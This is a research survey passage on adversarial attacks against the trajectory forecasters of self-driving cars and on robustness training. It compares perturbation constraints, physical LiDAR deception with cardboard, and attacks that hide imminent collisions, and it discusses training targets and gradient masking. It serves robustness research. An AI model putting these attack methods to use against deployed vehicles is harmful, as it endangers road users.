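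Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, a forecaster that can also use a map. They drew 100 scenes each from nuScenes, Apolloscape and NGSIM, which contains highway traffic. On average, the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%.

On Apolloscape, ADE rose by 239% with the usual 1-metre bound and still rose by 86% with a bound of 0.2 metres. An attack that used only the forecaster's outputs did about as well as one that used its gradients, probably because a short history has few coordinates to search. About 90% of the altered histories also raised the error of a forecaster other than the one they targeted, so an attacker may not need to know which model a car runs.

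On unaltered Apolloscape histories, Trajectron++ was more accurate than FQA, with an ADE of 1.31 metres against 2.37, but under attack it was less accurate, with 7.11 metres against 5.64. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ is more vulnerable because it uses features computed from every position, which gives an attacker more ways to affect the forecast. A map helps because the attacker cannot alter it. Adding one to Trajectron++ lowered ADE by 22% on unaltered histories and by 31% on altered ones.

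Even with the limits, the altered histories did not look like ordinary driving. In many of them, acceleration changed repeatedly. A simple threshold on the variance of acceleration flagged 88% of the altered histories, but it also flagged 27% of normal ones.

### Perturbing acceleration and steering

In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues objected that dataset statistics are too coarse to define realistic driving. The highest recorded acceleration in nuScenes exceeds 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage. This alone doesn't prove their point, because a limit of three standard deviations can be well below the maximum, and Zhang and colleagues checked by hand that their limits were physically reasonable. The stronger evidence is that 9% to 14% of the paths from Zhang's attack turned more sharply than a car can.

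Cao and colleagues instead perturb what a driver controls: the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. The kinematic bicycle model converts these controls into a path. It simplifies the car to one front and one rear wheel and ignores skidding. If v is the speed, ψ the heading, (x, y) the position and Δt the time step, then

v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t Δt

ψ_{t+1} = ψ_t + v_t κ_t Δt

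x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t cos(ψ_t) Δt

y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t sin(ψ_t) Δt

For example, a car driving at 10 metres per second around a bend with a 50-metre radius (κ = 0.02) turns by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, in half a second.

The attacker can no longer move each position independently, because a change in speed carries over to later steps. Take the simple forecaster again, with half-metre shifts and half-second steps. Suppose the attacker may change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and must keep the car's initial position and speed. Braking to move x₋₁ back by half a metre would also slow the car over the next step. The worst attack therefore leaves x₋₁ unchanged and speeds the car up over the last step, which moves x₀ forward by half a metre. The last predicted position moves by 0.5 + 12 × 0.5 = 6.5 metres, about half the earlier 12.5.

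Before perturbing the controls, the program has to recover them from the recorded positions. It can do this by running the equations backwards, but positions half a second apart give poor estimates of acceleration and curvature. Cao and colleagues therefore reconstruct a denser path. They connect the recorded positions with straight lines, compute the controls along those lines, and adjust these controls by gradient descent to bring the path close to the recorded positions, with a penalty for motion beyond a vehicle's limits.

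The attack starts from the reconstructed controls and takes 30 PGD steps. The bicycle equations are differentiable, so the attack can compute the gradient of the forecast error with respect to each control. The objective rewards forecast error and penalizes straying more than 1 metre from the original path, breaking vehicle limits and coming close to other road users. Clipping works again because each control has its own upper and lower limit. But the 1-metre limit is only a penalty, so an attack can exceed it if the gain in error is large enough.

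Cao and colleagues compared the attacks on 150 nuScenes scenes, using forecasters with maps. They also ran Zhang's attack with corrected vehicle limits.

| Attack | ADE, AgentFormer (m) | ADE, Trajectron++ (m) | Paths that turn too sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 | 10–12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected limits | 1.88 | 1.93 | 0% |
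| AdvDO, final state fixed | 2.23 | 2.48 | 0% |
| AdvDO, initial state fixed | 3.39 | 3.20 | 0% |

The last row shows that realistic perturbations can be harmful, even though those in the third row have little effect. The corrected version of Zhang's attack probably fails because its search is poor. It shrinks the whole perturbation to meet the limits, so very little remains when the limits are tight.

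In the fourth row, the final state is fixed, so the car's position and motion at the moment of prediction are as recorded. A forecaster that only extended the last velocity would hardly be affected. AgentFormer's error still rose by 22% and that of Trajectron++ by 32%, so both must use older parts of the history.

Five people with driving licences judged, on average, only 2.2 of 50 paths altered by AdvDO to break traffic rules. But Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, criticized the method because its paths gradually drift away from the recorded ones and connect poorly to the recorded future. Their own attack first finds a path that worsens the forecast, ignoring vehicle limits. It then simulates a car that follows this path as closely as its steering allows and heads for the first recorded future position.

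Accelerations in the resulting paths were at most 1.8 m/s² in every scene, whereas about 10% of the paths from Zhang's attack exceeded 6 m/s². These gentler paths still raised the ADE of Trajectron++ with a map from 1.99 to 5.34 metres on nuScenes.

### Attacks on consecutive predictions

The attacks described so far target a single forecast. A self-driving car makes a new forecast at every time step, so a bad one may be replaced half a second later. Zhang and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues in *AdvDO*, therefore also attacked several consecutive forecasts by adding up their losses. This is harder because the histories overlap, so the same altered position has to work in several of them.

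The simple forecaster shows why this is harder. To push a forecast forward, the attacker needs x₀ ahead of its recorded position and x₋₁ behind. At the next prediction, x₀ is the second-to-last position, so the attacker needs it behind instead. With ε = 0.5, the attacker has only 1 metre of relative movement to spread over all the predictions. Averaged over six predictions, the last forecast position moves forward by at most 2.5 metres, compared with 12.5 metres for a single prediction.

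The attacker could instead alternate between forward and backward shifts. Each forecast would then be 12.5 metres off, in the opposite direction from the one before. This would keep ADE high without imitating any steady manoeuvre, and would require accelerations of 8 m/s².

The results of Zhang and colleagues on Apolloscape are consistent with this. When they extended the attack from one prediction to three seconds of predictions, the increase in ADE fell from 239% to 142%. The error in a chosen direction fell much further, from 6.31 to 1.55 metres along the road and from 2.49 to 0.95 metres across it. Longer attacks can still be dangerous, since a three-second attack produced the false lane change that would have caused emergency braking.

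Cao and colleagues tested how such attacks affect a planner. In the table below, "replanning" means the planner made a new plan every half second while the attack covered six consecutive predictions. Without replanning, it followed one six-second plan to the end. The rule-based planner keeps to the middle of the lane, while the optimizing planner can choose other paths.

| Planner | Collisions in 150 scenes | Scenes where the car left the road |
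|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, single plan | 26 | 0 |
| Rule-based, replanning | 12 | 0 |
| Optimizing, single plan | 10 | 43 |
| Optimizing, replanning | 7 | 23 |

Replanning prevented many of the accidents but far from all. The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths and could not brake or swerve, so the collision counts are probably too high.

### A loose set or a realistic one

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of limit on one forecaster, Trajectron++. They attacked it on left turns from a driving simulator, with ten positions per second and shifts of at most 0.9 metres. They also tried altering the recorded future.

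| What the attack may change | ADE (m) | Mean acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Positions | 4.05 | 53 |
| Positions, within dataset statistics | 3.07 | 49 |
| Acceleration and curvature | 1.03 | 1.7 |

The two position-based attacks also required the vehicle to turn with an average radius of about 5 centimetres. Schumann and colleagues conclude that much of the fragility in earlier studies comes from inputs that no vehicle could produce. Their set-up probably exaggerates the contrast, since frequent sampling makes position limits very loose. The simulator data also contain collisions, whose violent motion widens the statistical limits. But the gap is also large on nuScenes, where positions are sampled only twice per second. With a tolerance of about 1 metre, AgentFormer's ADE reached 8.57 metres under the plain coordinate bound and 3.39 metres under AdvDO.

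The main argument for a loose set is the safety margin it provides. The worst error over the whole box is at least as large as the worst error over any realistic subset, so a forecaster that withstands every change in the box also withstands the realistic ones. This holds even if the researchers' model of a car is wrong. The box is also easy to search, and it works for pedestrians, whom a bicycle model does not describe.

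Training a forecaster to resist every change within the margin makes it less accurate on unaltered histories. To resist the half-metre shifts in the first example, it has to give less weight to the last observed speed, which it needs to predict real braking. Training on 5-centimetre turns uses model capacity on situations that never occur. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues found that training on their more realistic attacks reduced accuracy on unaltered histories less than training on Zhang's did.

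A set of realistic changes can still contain severe attacks. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) attacked two forecasters on recordings of German roundabouts, allowing only drivable paths and shifts of at most 25 centimetres. Under the same limits, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose from 0.116 to 4.99 metres, while that of ADAPT rose only from 0.537 to 0.655 metres.

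Some recent work has moved back towards looser limits. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets no explicit limits on vehicle motion. The attack starts from an altered path that causes a wrong forecast, then moves it as close to the recorded path as it can while the forecast stays wrong. With shifts below 0.45 metres, it made the forecaster predict a false manoeuvre in 41% to 81% of cases. The researchers argue that closeness keeps the path realistic, but closeness alone cannot guarantee this. At two positions per second, alternating shifts of 0.45 metres can imply an acceleration of 7.2 m/s².

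The choice should depend on what δ represents. If an attacker has to drive the altered path, limits on acceleration and curvature make sense. But Lou, Zhu and colleagues point out in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) that following a precomputed path exactly is difficult. They instead placed objects such as pieces of cardboard around a parked car, so that the self-driving car's perception software misjudged its position and the forecaster predicted that it would pull out. In tests on nuScenes, this attack caused collisions in up to 63% of cases. Because the car was parked, the errors in its recorded history did not have to form a drivable path. For errors of this kind, a plain bound on each coordinate may be more realistic.

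## What the correct forecast is once the history has changed

Adversarial training of a forecaster usually pairs the altered history X + δ with the recorded future Y, the path the car took after the unaltered history. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, keep the real future as the target because the perturbation is very small. The implied argument is that a small change leaves the manoeuvre the same, and that the same manoeuvre leads to the same future.

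A small change to the history can alter the correct forecast, and so can a change that leaves the manoeuvre the same. Shifting two positions by half a metre can greatly alter a car's apparent speed, and two cars that both drive straight on can end up 12 metres apart after six seconds if one is 2 metres per second faster. Jiao and colleagues also require their forecaster to recognise whether the vehicle is going straight, left or right, and they take that label, like the future path, from the unaltered drive. The label often stays correct when the exact positions do not, which helps their method.

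### Measurement errors and real changes in driving

Whether Y stays correct depends on what δ represents. If δ is an error in the perception software's estimate of where the car was, as in the cardboard attack of Lou and colleagues, the car's actual motion is unchanged. The car therefore still follows Y, however large δ is.

Suppose a driver really drove the altered path. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 10 metres per second, two half-metre shifts raised its speed over the last step to 12 metres per second. A forecaster that extends the last step then predicts that the car will be 72.5 metres ahead after six seconds, while the recorded car was 60 metres ahead.

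| What happened | Actual position after 6 s (m) | Error of a 72.5 m forecast (m) | Error of a 60 m forecast (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tracker was wrong | 60 | 12.5 | 0 |
| The driver sped up and kept the new speed | 72.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

In the second row, adversarial training with Y as the target penalizes the correct forecast. The driver would have to brake at 6 m/s² over the next half-second to return to the recorded path, so Y is still possible but no longer likely. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that after a large change to the history, it is unclear whether the forecast moved because the model is fragile or because the history now means something else.

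The forecaster receives the same numbers in both rows. If half of the cars that seem to be doing 12 metres per second have really sped up and the other half are tracking errors, the single forecast with the lowest mean squared error is 66.25 metres, which is wrong in both cases. The best forecast depends on how common attacks and errors are compared with real accelerations. Adversarial training sets this ratio through the share of altered histories in each batch, usually without estimating the real ratio.

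One result from *AdvDO* largely avoids this ambiguity. The attack had to keep the car's position and motion at the moment of prediction as recorded, so the car could still follow Y without any correction. Forecast errors rose anyway, and a change of speed at that moment can't explain the increase. Errors rose much more when the attack could change the car's final position and motion too, but some of the extra error may come from correctly forecasting a car that is now moving differently.

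Image classifiers have a milder version of the problem. In *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue that a perturbation can make an image more ambiguous while its label stays the same. If the altered image has a 10% chance of belonging to another class, copying the old label is like mislabelling at least 10% of such images. They also prove a lower bound on this noise, which grows with ε when perturbations are small.

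In one experiment, they trained a network in the ordinary way on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with fixed adversarial perturbations. It overfitted markedly at ε = 16, but not on the original images or on images with much larger random noise. Their remedy is to relabel the altered images with the predictions of an adversarially trained classifier. This would be harder for forecasters. A forecaster trained on unaltered histories can't supply the new targets, because the doubt is about whether its forecasts for altered histories are correct, and an adversarially trained one has already learned from the old targets.

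### How the answer can leak into the altered history

In ordinary training, the pairs of history and future come from a fixed joint distribution p(X, Y), which describes how often each history occurs together with each future. From these pairs, the forecaster learns p(Y | X), the probability of each future given the history. In adversarial training, the altered history is

X′ = X + δ(X, Y, θ)

because the attack chooses δ by looking at the history, the recorded future and the current model. The pairs (X′, Y) therefore come from a distribution that changes whenever θ does. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues identify this as a source of unstable training, and they add unaltered pairs to the loss because the distribution of those pairs stays fixed.

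The formula also shows that δ depends on Y, so the altered history can contain information about the true future. For example, suppose two cars have the same history of a steady 10 metres per second, then one brakes and the other accelerates. The forecaster that extends the last step predicts 60 metres for both. The attack shifts each forecast further from the truth, so it raises the forecast for the braking car and lowers it for the accelerating one.

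| | Actual position after 6 s (m) | Speed over last step after the attack (m/s) | Forecast (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that brakes | 40 | 12 | 72.5 |
| Car that accelerates | 80 | 8 | 47.5 |

The original histories were identical, so a forecaster could not tell from them what each car would do. After the alteration, the car that seems to speed up is the one that will brake. A forecaster trained on these pairs could learn to predict 40 metres whenever the last step looks fast. Its error under this attack would be zero, lower than any single forecast could achieve on the unaltered histories, but on the road it would predict braking for a car that had really accelerated.

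A new search against this forecaster would defeat the trick by making the braking car look slow instead, so the problem is most likely when the attack is weak or predictable.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found this effect in image classifiers and named it label leaking. They say a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image altered using the true label but misclassifies the same image altered without it. They trained a network on ImageNet with the fast gradient sign method, which uses the true label. The network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of attacked ones at ε = 8. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks was also more accurate on images attacked that way than on clean ones.

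Kurakin and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when attacks took many steps or did not use the true label. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the effect even without the true label, and attributes it to one-step training, which bends the network's loss so that a step meant to raise the loss can lower it.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) suggests that attacks with many steps can also leave information in the input that a network can learn. The researchers used 250 steps of PGD to push the images of each class towards a particular other class. A network trained on these images with their original labels scored 6% on CIFAR-10, while a network of the same design scored 79% when trained with the labels of the classes the images had been pushed towards. But these perturbations were fixed in advance, whereas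 adversarial training computes new ones against the current model. That difference probably matters more than the number of steps.

No published study appears to have tested trajectory forecasters for label leaking. A simple test would be to attack an adversarially trained forecaster twice, once using Y and once replacing Y with its forecast from the unaltered history. Lower error under the attack that uses Y would suggest a leak.

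Some attacks on other forecasters already work without Y, because an attacker cannot know the future. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) replaces Y with the model's own forecast plus a little random noise. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) describes a similar substitution. In such attacks δ depends only on the history, the model and chance, so X′ cannot contain more information about Y than X does.

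However, removing the true answer from the attack may weaken the training. When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step attacks against its predicted label, its accuracy under attack at ε = 8 was 40.9%, compared with 37.9% without adversarial training. Training on attacks that pushed each image towards the class the network ranked least likely gave 76.2%. A forecaster has no list of classes from which to choose such a target.

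### Changing the past and the future together

Schumann and colleagues also addressed the problem of a changed future in their 2025 experiments on simulated left turns. They give the example of an attacker who intends to turn left but wants the self-driving car to predict otherwise. If the altered approach makes the turn physically impossible, the attacker will not turn left, so the forecast will be correct and the attack will have failed. But an evaluation that compares the forecast with the recorded left turn would count the attack as a success.

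Their program therefore alters the history and the future together. Like AdvDO, it perturbs acceleration and curvature, but it does so over the whole recorded drive and computes one continuous path, so the altered future starts where the altered history ends. To keep the altered path close to the recorded one, the loss includes the penalty

−ln(0.9 − d)

where d is the distance from the recorded path in metres. The penalty grows without limit as d approaches 0.9. For the history, the program measures d between positions at the same moment. For the future, it uses the distance to the nearest point on the recorded path, so the car may arrive early or late but has to follow roughly the same route.

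The table shows results for Trajectron++ predicting 1.2 seconds ahead. The last column gives the largest shift in the history, averaged over scenes.

| Attack maximizes | Future constrained | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Largest shift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.115 | 0.283 | – |
| ADE | No | 1.030 | 1.604 | 0.841 |
| ADE | Yes | 0.250 | 0.470 | 0.150 |
| FDE | No | 1.059 | 1.651 | 0.856 |
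| FDE | Yes | 0.581 | 0.943 | 0.459 |

Constraining the future greatly reduced the damage, but mainly because it made the attacks smaller. Each metre of shift added about 1.1 metres to the ADE without the constraint, and still added 0.9 to 1.0 metres with it.

The 0.250 in the third row also can't be the worst case, because the attack on FDE, under the same constraints, found altered histories with an average ADE of 0.581 metres, more than twice as high. The penalty probably stopped the attack on ADE well before it reached the 0.9-metre limit.

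Schumann and colleagues argue that without a constraint on the future, the recorded future Y "no longer has any connection" to the altered history, so comparing it with the forecast reveals nothing about robustness. That claim is too strong if δ represents a measurement error. Their own ADE and FDE metrics also still compare the forecast with Y, even though the altered car may be ahead of or behind its recorded position. The constraint ensures that the car could still complete its manoeuvre, but it does not provide a new correct forecast.

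In their later work on randomized smoothing, Schumann and colleagues call this the only available method that both produces realistic attacks and preserves the vehicle's original behaviour. But with the version of AdvDO that fixes the final state, the vehicle can also still follow its recorded future.

The 2025 experiments included a new attack, the false-negative collision attack, in which the altered future matters most. It hides an upcoming crash from the forecaster by searching for a drive whose future includes a collision with the self-driving car but whose history leaves the forecast almost unchanged. An ordinary collision attack instead makes the forecaster predict a crash that will not happen, so the self-driving car brakes unnecessarily.

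With perturbed acceleration and curvature, this attack produced a collision course in 72% of scenes, although the largest shift in the history averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres. The ADE, measured against the recorded future, Y, was between 0.105 and 0.123 metres, about the same as the 0.115 metres without an attack. ADE therefore does not reveal the attack, because the forecast is still close to Y but the car no longer follows it. Adversarial training with Y as the target would reward this forecast.

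It is less clear that the forecaster is at fault. A driver who increases acceleration by 2 m/s² after the forecast can be 1.4 metres further along the road 1.2 seconds later, and no forecaster can infer that decision from the past if the driver has not yet made it. The attack seems to be better evidence that planners should keep a safe distance than that forecasters need different training.

### How other road users would respond

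The recorded futures of the other road users are responses to what the altered car really did. If the alteration represents a tracker error, the other drivers saw the car's true path, so their recorded futures are still correct. If it represents a real move of half a metre towards the next lane, a driver there might slow down, and it would be correct to forecast this. Jiao and colleagues alter one vehicle's history and leave the others as recorded, so their training data contain no such responses.

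In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues found that the average forecast error for the other road users under attack was 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 with Trajectron++, not far above the 1.83 and 1.88 metres these forecasters scored without an attack. They also estimated how much each attack changed the altered car's influence on the others' movements. The change was 2.33 for the attack of Zhang and colleagues and 1.12 to 1.34 for the two versions of AdvDO. Smoother attacks therefore leave the others' recorded futures closer to valid.

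Many road users would not respond to the change. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to watch recorded drives and mark every road user who influenced the self-driving car. They counted a road user as relevant if any of five people marked it, and on average only 13% were relevant. Deleting the others should leave the car's correct path unchanged. Y therefore remains the correct forecast when f(X + ΔX) = f(X) = Y, where f is the true relation between scene and path, and ΔX is the deletion.

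These deletions often changed forecasts that should have stayed the same. For each scene, Roelofs and colleagues compared the best-of-six error before and after deleting the irrelevant road users. The average absolute change was 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. The mean error barely changed, from 0.376 to 0.395 metres for one model, because the error fell in many scenes and rose in others.

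But forecasters can also react too little. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) used simulations to show how a road user would move if one neighbour were absent. Forecasters were already fairly robust to removing neighbours that had no influence, but they underestimated the effect of removing those that did. Training a forecaster to keep its predictions for everyone else fixed when one car's driving changes could make it underestimate such effects even more.

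### Choosing a target for training

Keeping Y is right when δ represents errors in perception. It also takes the least work, since it needs no new futures. If δ represents real driving, keeping Y trains the forecaster to discount real changes in speed.

Another option is to keep δ small enough that Y is still approximately right even if the changed history is real driving. As in the earlier example, a car that keeps the speed implied by two opposite shifts of ε ends up 25ε from its recorded position after 12 steps. To keep that difference within 1 metre, ε must be at most 4 centimetres, less than a tenth of the half-metre bound that Cao and colleagues used. Training within such a tight bound would probably cover few of the tracking errors that matter.

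Restricting what the attack may change is more promising than restricting how much it may change. AdvDO with a fixed final state does this, and so does deleting only irrelevant road users. Roelofs and colleagues randomly removed stationary road users during training, which required no human labels. One forecaster's error fell from 0.900 to 0.819 metres on the original scenes, and from 0.945 to 0.837 metres on scenes with all irrelevant road users deleted. Because the training removals were random, these results are weak evidence about worst-case attacks.

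Larger changes in driving require a new Y. Several methods can generate one:

- *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a forecaster that takes one driver's future path as an input and predicts how another driver will respond.
- *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) uses learned driving behaviour to simulate every vehicle. In one demonstration, the researchers made one car brake for five seconds and simulated the others again.
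- *CounterScene* (2026) presents a traffic model that feeds each predicted scene back in as the next input, so the other vehicles can react when one of them changes its motion.

The generated future is only as accurate as the model that produces it. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns that conditioning a model on an action does not by itself show how the world would respond to that action. In recorded traffic, for example, neighbouring cars often brake together because a light has turned red. A model trained on this data may predict that one car's braking makes the others brake, even when the light is green. A forecaster trained on the generated futures would learn the same mistake.

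## Attacking a forecaster that predicts several possible futures

A car waiting at a junction may turn left or right. If a forecaster returns one path and is trained on squared error, its best prediction is the average of the two turns, which runs straight into the kerb. Most forecasters therefore return several futures. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes the aim as a small set of representative paths with meaningful confidence scores. Having several paths complicates the inner maximization because the attacker no longer has a single path to push away from Y. In many forecasters the paths also depend on random draws, so the same history gives a different forecast each time.

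### How a latent code selects a future

In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues adversarially trained AgentFormer, which is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), and Social GAN, which is a conditional generative adversarial network. Each model combines the history X with a latent code Z, a short list of random numbers, to produce one future, so drawing K codes gives K futures.

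In a CVAE, one network computes a mean μ(X) and a standard deviation σ(X) from the history, and the program draws Z from the normal distribution with those values. This distribution, p(Z | X), is the prior. A second network, the decoder, turns the history and the code into a future. The probability of a future combines all the codes that could lead to it:

p(Y | X) = ∫ p(Y | X, Z) p(Z | X) dZ

During training, a third network, the encoder, receives the recorded future as well as the history. Its distribution q(Z | X, Y) favours codes that fit what actually happened. The training loss has three terms:

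L = −E_q[ log p(Y | X, Z) ] + KL( q(Z | X, Y) ‖ p(Z | X) ) + min over k of ‖Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Y‖²

The first term is small when the decoder can reproduce the recorded future from the encoder's codes. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Minimizing it brings the encoder's distribution and the prior closer together, which is needed because on the road there is no recorded future to encode, so the codes have to come from the prior. For the third term, the program draws K codes from the prior, decodes them into futures, and penalizes only the one closest to Y, so the others can cover other manoeuvres.

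Some CVAEs multiply the second term by a weight β. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) shows the effect of β in a scene where one car has to yield to another. With a small β, the sampled futures included yielding, turning left and driving straight on. With a larger β, the futures were still plausible but differed little.

Social GAN draws Z from a standard normal distribution, whatever the history. Its loss is

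L = E[ log D(Y | X) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(X, Z) | X)) ] + min over k of ‖Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ − Y‖²

where G is the generator and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a future is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the first two terms and the generator to lower the last two. An altered history can change the future that the generator makes from a given code, but not how likely that code is. In a CVAE, it can change both.

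### Best-of-K error

Written out, the best-of-K ADE is

minADE_K = min over k of ADE( Ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾, Y )

Best-of-K error depends only on the most accurate of the K predicted futures, however absurd the others are. Cao and colleagues use K = 5, *TrajFlow* (2025) uses 6, and studies of pedestrians often use 20. In the yielding scene from *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, a transformer with a fixed set of futures included one in which both cars suddenly drove backwards. That prediction would not increase best-of-K error as long as another future in the set was accurate.

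Suppose a forecaster gives the waiting car a 0.6 probability of turning left and 0.4 of turning right, and the car turns left. The probability that five independent samples all miss the left turn is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If an attack lowers the probability of left to 0.1 without changing the shape of either path, the probability that all five miss rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 20 samples, it is only about 12% after the attack, so the same attack looks much weaker when researchers score it with a larger K.

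### Why gradients through random samples mislead the attack

The naive attack, as Cao and colleagues define it, looks for the δ that maximizes the smallest squared error among K sampled futures. At the junction, 99% of draws of K samples contain at least one left turn, and the minimum uses only the closest sample. The gradient therefore mainly reflects how to shift that left turn a little, perhaps by slowing the car, and contains very little information about how to make left turns less likely.

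To measure the difference with a simple decoder, suppose the code Z is a single number with standard deviation 1, and the car ends up −10 · tanh(2Z) metres to the left. Codes well below zero give a left turn of about 10 metres, and codes well above zero give an equal right turn. If the mean of Z is −0.25, the probability of a left turn is 0.6. To lower it to 0.1, the attacker has to raise the mean to 1.28. The table shows how fast the error grows, in metres per unit increase in the mean, for three ways the attacker can measure it. For the closest of five samples, the table uses a typical code, 1.16 below the mean.

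| Probability of left before the attack | Closest of five samples | Path from the mean code | Average over many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.28 | 15.6 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.00007 | 0.007 | 0.77 |

In the first row, the closest sample is so clearly a left turn that a small change in the mean barely moves it. PGD often uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient would not weaken the attack if it could change only the mean. But altering the history also changes the speed and shape of the path, and those effects can easily outweigh a gradient of 0.28. PGD then uses its steps to change speed and shape instead. The samples also change from step to step, so consecutive steps may push in different directions.

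This is gradient masking, where the model has a weakness but its gradients do not lead the attack to it. For classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identified random components as one cause. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, add that five common warning signs of masking do not catch every case, so a model that shows none of them may still appear robust only because of masking. Likewise, a forecaster with low error under the naive attack may be no more robust than any other. If the naive attack also supplies the training examples, the forecaster learns from perturbations far from the worst case.

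### The deterministic attack

Cao and colleagues removed the randomness by replacing the sampled code with its mean:

δ = argmax over δ ∈ S of ‖ Ŷ(X + δ, Ẑ) − Y ‖², with Ẑ = μ(X + δ)

At each PGD step, the program computes the mean code for the current altered history, decodes it into one path and measures that path's squared error. The gradient reaches δ both through the decoder's direct use of the history and through the mean code, so the attack can bend the path or move the code towards a different manoeuvre. For Social GAN, the mean code is zero because the code follows a standard normal distribution.

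The researchers compared this deterministic attack with two attacks on parts of the model. The context attack maximizes the distance between the encoded histories f(X) and f(X + δ), where f is the network that summarizes the history for the decoder. The latent attack maximizes KL( q(Z | X, Y) ‖ q(Z | X + δ, Y) ), the change in the encoder's distribution over codes. They tested all three on a normally trained mini-AgentFormer, a reduced version of AgentFormer with no map and a single transformer layer. The deterministic attack raised the error most, and training against it also gave the lowest ADE under attack.

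Cao and colleagues explain that the two partial attacks maximize a change inside the model, while the deterministic attack maximizes the forecast error. A large change in the encoded history may have little effect on the decoder's output, or may even bring the forecast closer to Y. The latent attack is further limited because it targets q, which the forecaster uses only in training. On the road, the forecaster draws its codes from the prior, and a perturbation that changes q may not change the prior as much.

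The latent and context attacks also avoid random sampling, so this comparison cannot show how much sampling weakens an attack. Measuring that would require running the naive attack on the same model with the same number of steps.

### What a single path can miss

The path from the mean code is only one of the futures a forecaster may produce. In the junction example, an attack that raises the mean from −0.25 to 0.25 changes this path from a left turn to a right turn. The path's error grows from 5.3 to 14.7 metres, so the attack looks successful when judged by this path. But the probability of a left turn is still 0.4, so five samples include at least one left turn 92% of the time, and the best-of-five error usually stays low.

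The second row of the table shows a different failure, which occurs when the forecaster is 99% sure of a left turn. The mean code then lies so far from the switch between manoeuvres that the gradient there nearly vanishes. The average over many samples has a gradient about a hundred times as large, because a few samples fall close to the switch.

These failures do not seem to have been severe for AgentFormer. Attacks computed on a single path nearly tripled its best-of-five ADE at the half-metre bound, so they evidently moved the sampled futures too.

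The main alternative is to average gradients over many random draws, a method known as expectation over transformation. It relies on the fact that, for a smooth model, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

∇_δ E_Z[ L(X + δ, Z) ] = E_Z[ ∇_δ L(X + δ, Z) ]

Cao and colleagues used this method when they attacked several consecutive predictions of a forecaster connected to a planner. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, attacked the average error of 100 futures sampled from Trajectron++. With 100 PGD steps, such an attack decodes 10,000 futures per scene, compared with 100 for an attack on a single path. That much computation is manageable for a test but heavy inside a training loop.

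The average error also differs from best-of-K error. An attacker can raise the average by moving an incorrect right-turn prediction further to the right, which leaves the prediction closest to the true path as accurate as before. Attacks on segmentation models waste effort in the same way when they raise the loss at pixels that are already misclassified.

If the decoder switches abruptly between manoeuvres, each sampled path has zero gradient with respect to the switch, so the average is also zero no matter how many samples the attacker takes. The attacker can instead weight each loss by the gradient of the log-probability of its code, using E_Z[ L · ∇ log p(Z | X + δ) ], which accounts for changes in how likely each code is. This estimate is correct on average but noisy.

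Attacks can also be found without gradients. *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) samples both altered histories and the forecaster's random outputs, then fits a linear function that estimates the error from the altered history. The function indicates which changes are most harmful, and the resulting attacks were comparable to those of PGD. For now, the most cautious test would run several of these attacks and keep the worst result, as SEA does for segmentation. No published study appears to have compared the deterministic attack with a well-sampled average on the same trajectory forecaster.

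Researchers also disagree about which outputs have to stay accurate. *TrajPAC* defines "label robustness" as requiring every possible output to stay within a distance s of Y. A forecaster that gives the junction car two possible turns fails this even without an attack, unless s is large enough to cover both. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a weaker requirement that applies only to the output closest to Y. *TrajPAC* also defines "pure robustness", which requires every output after the attack to lie close to some output from before it. This definition misses the most dangerous attack at the junction, which stops the forecaster from predicting any left turns, because every remaining right turn is still close to one of the original outputs.

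### Diffusion and flow-matching forecasters

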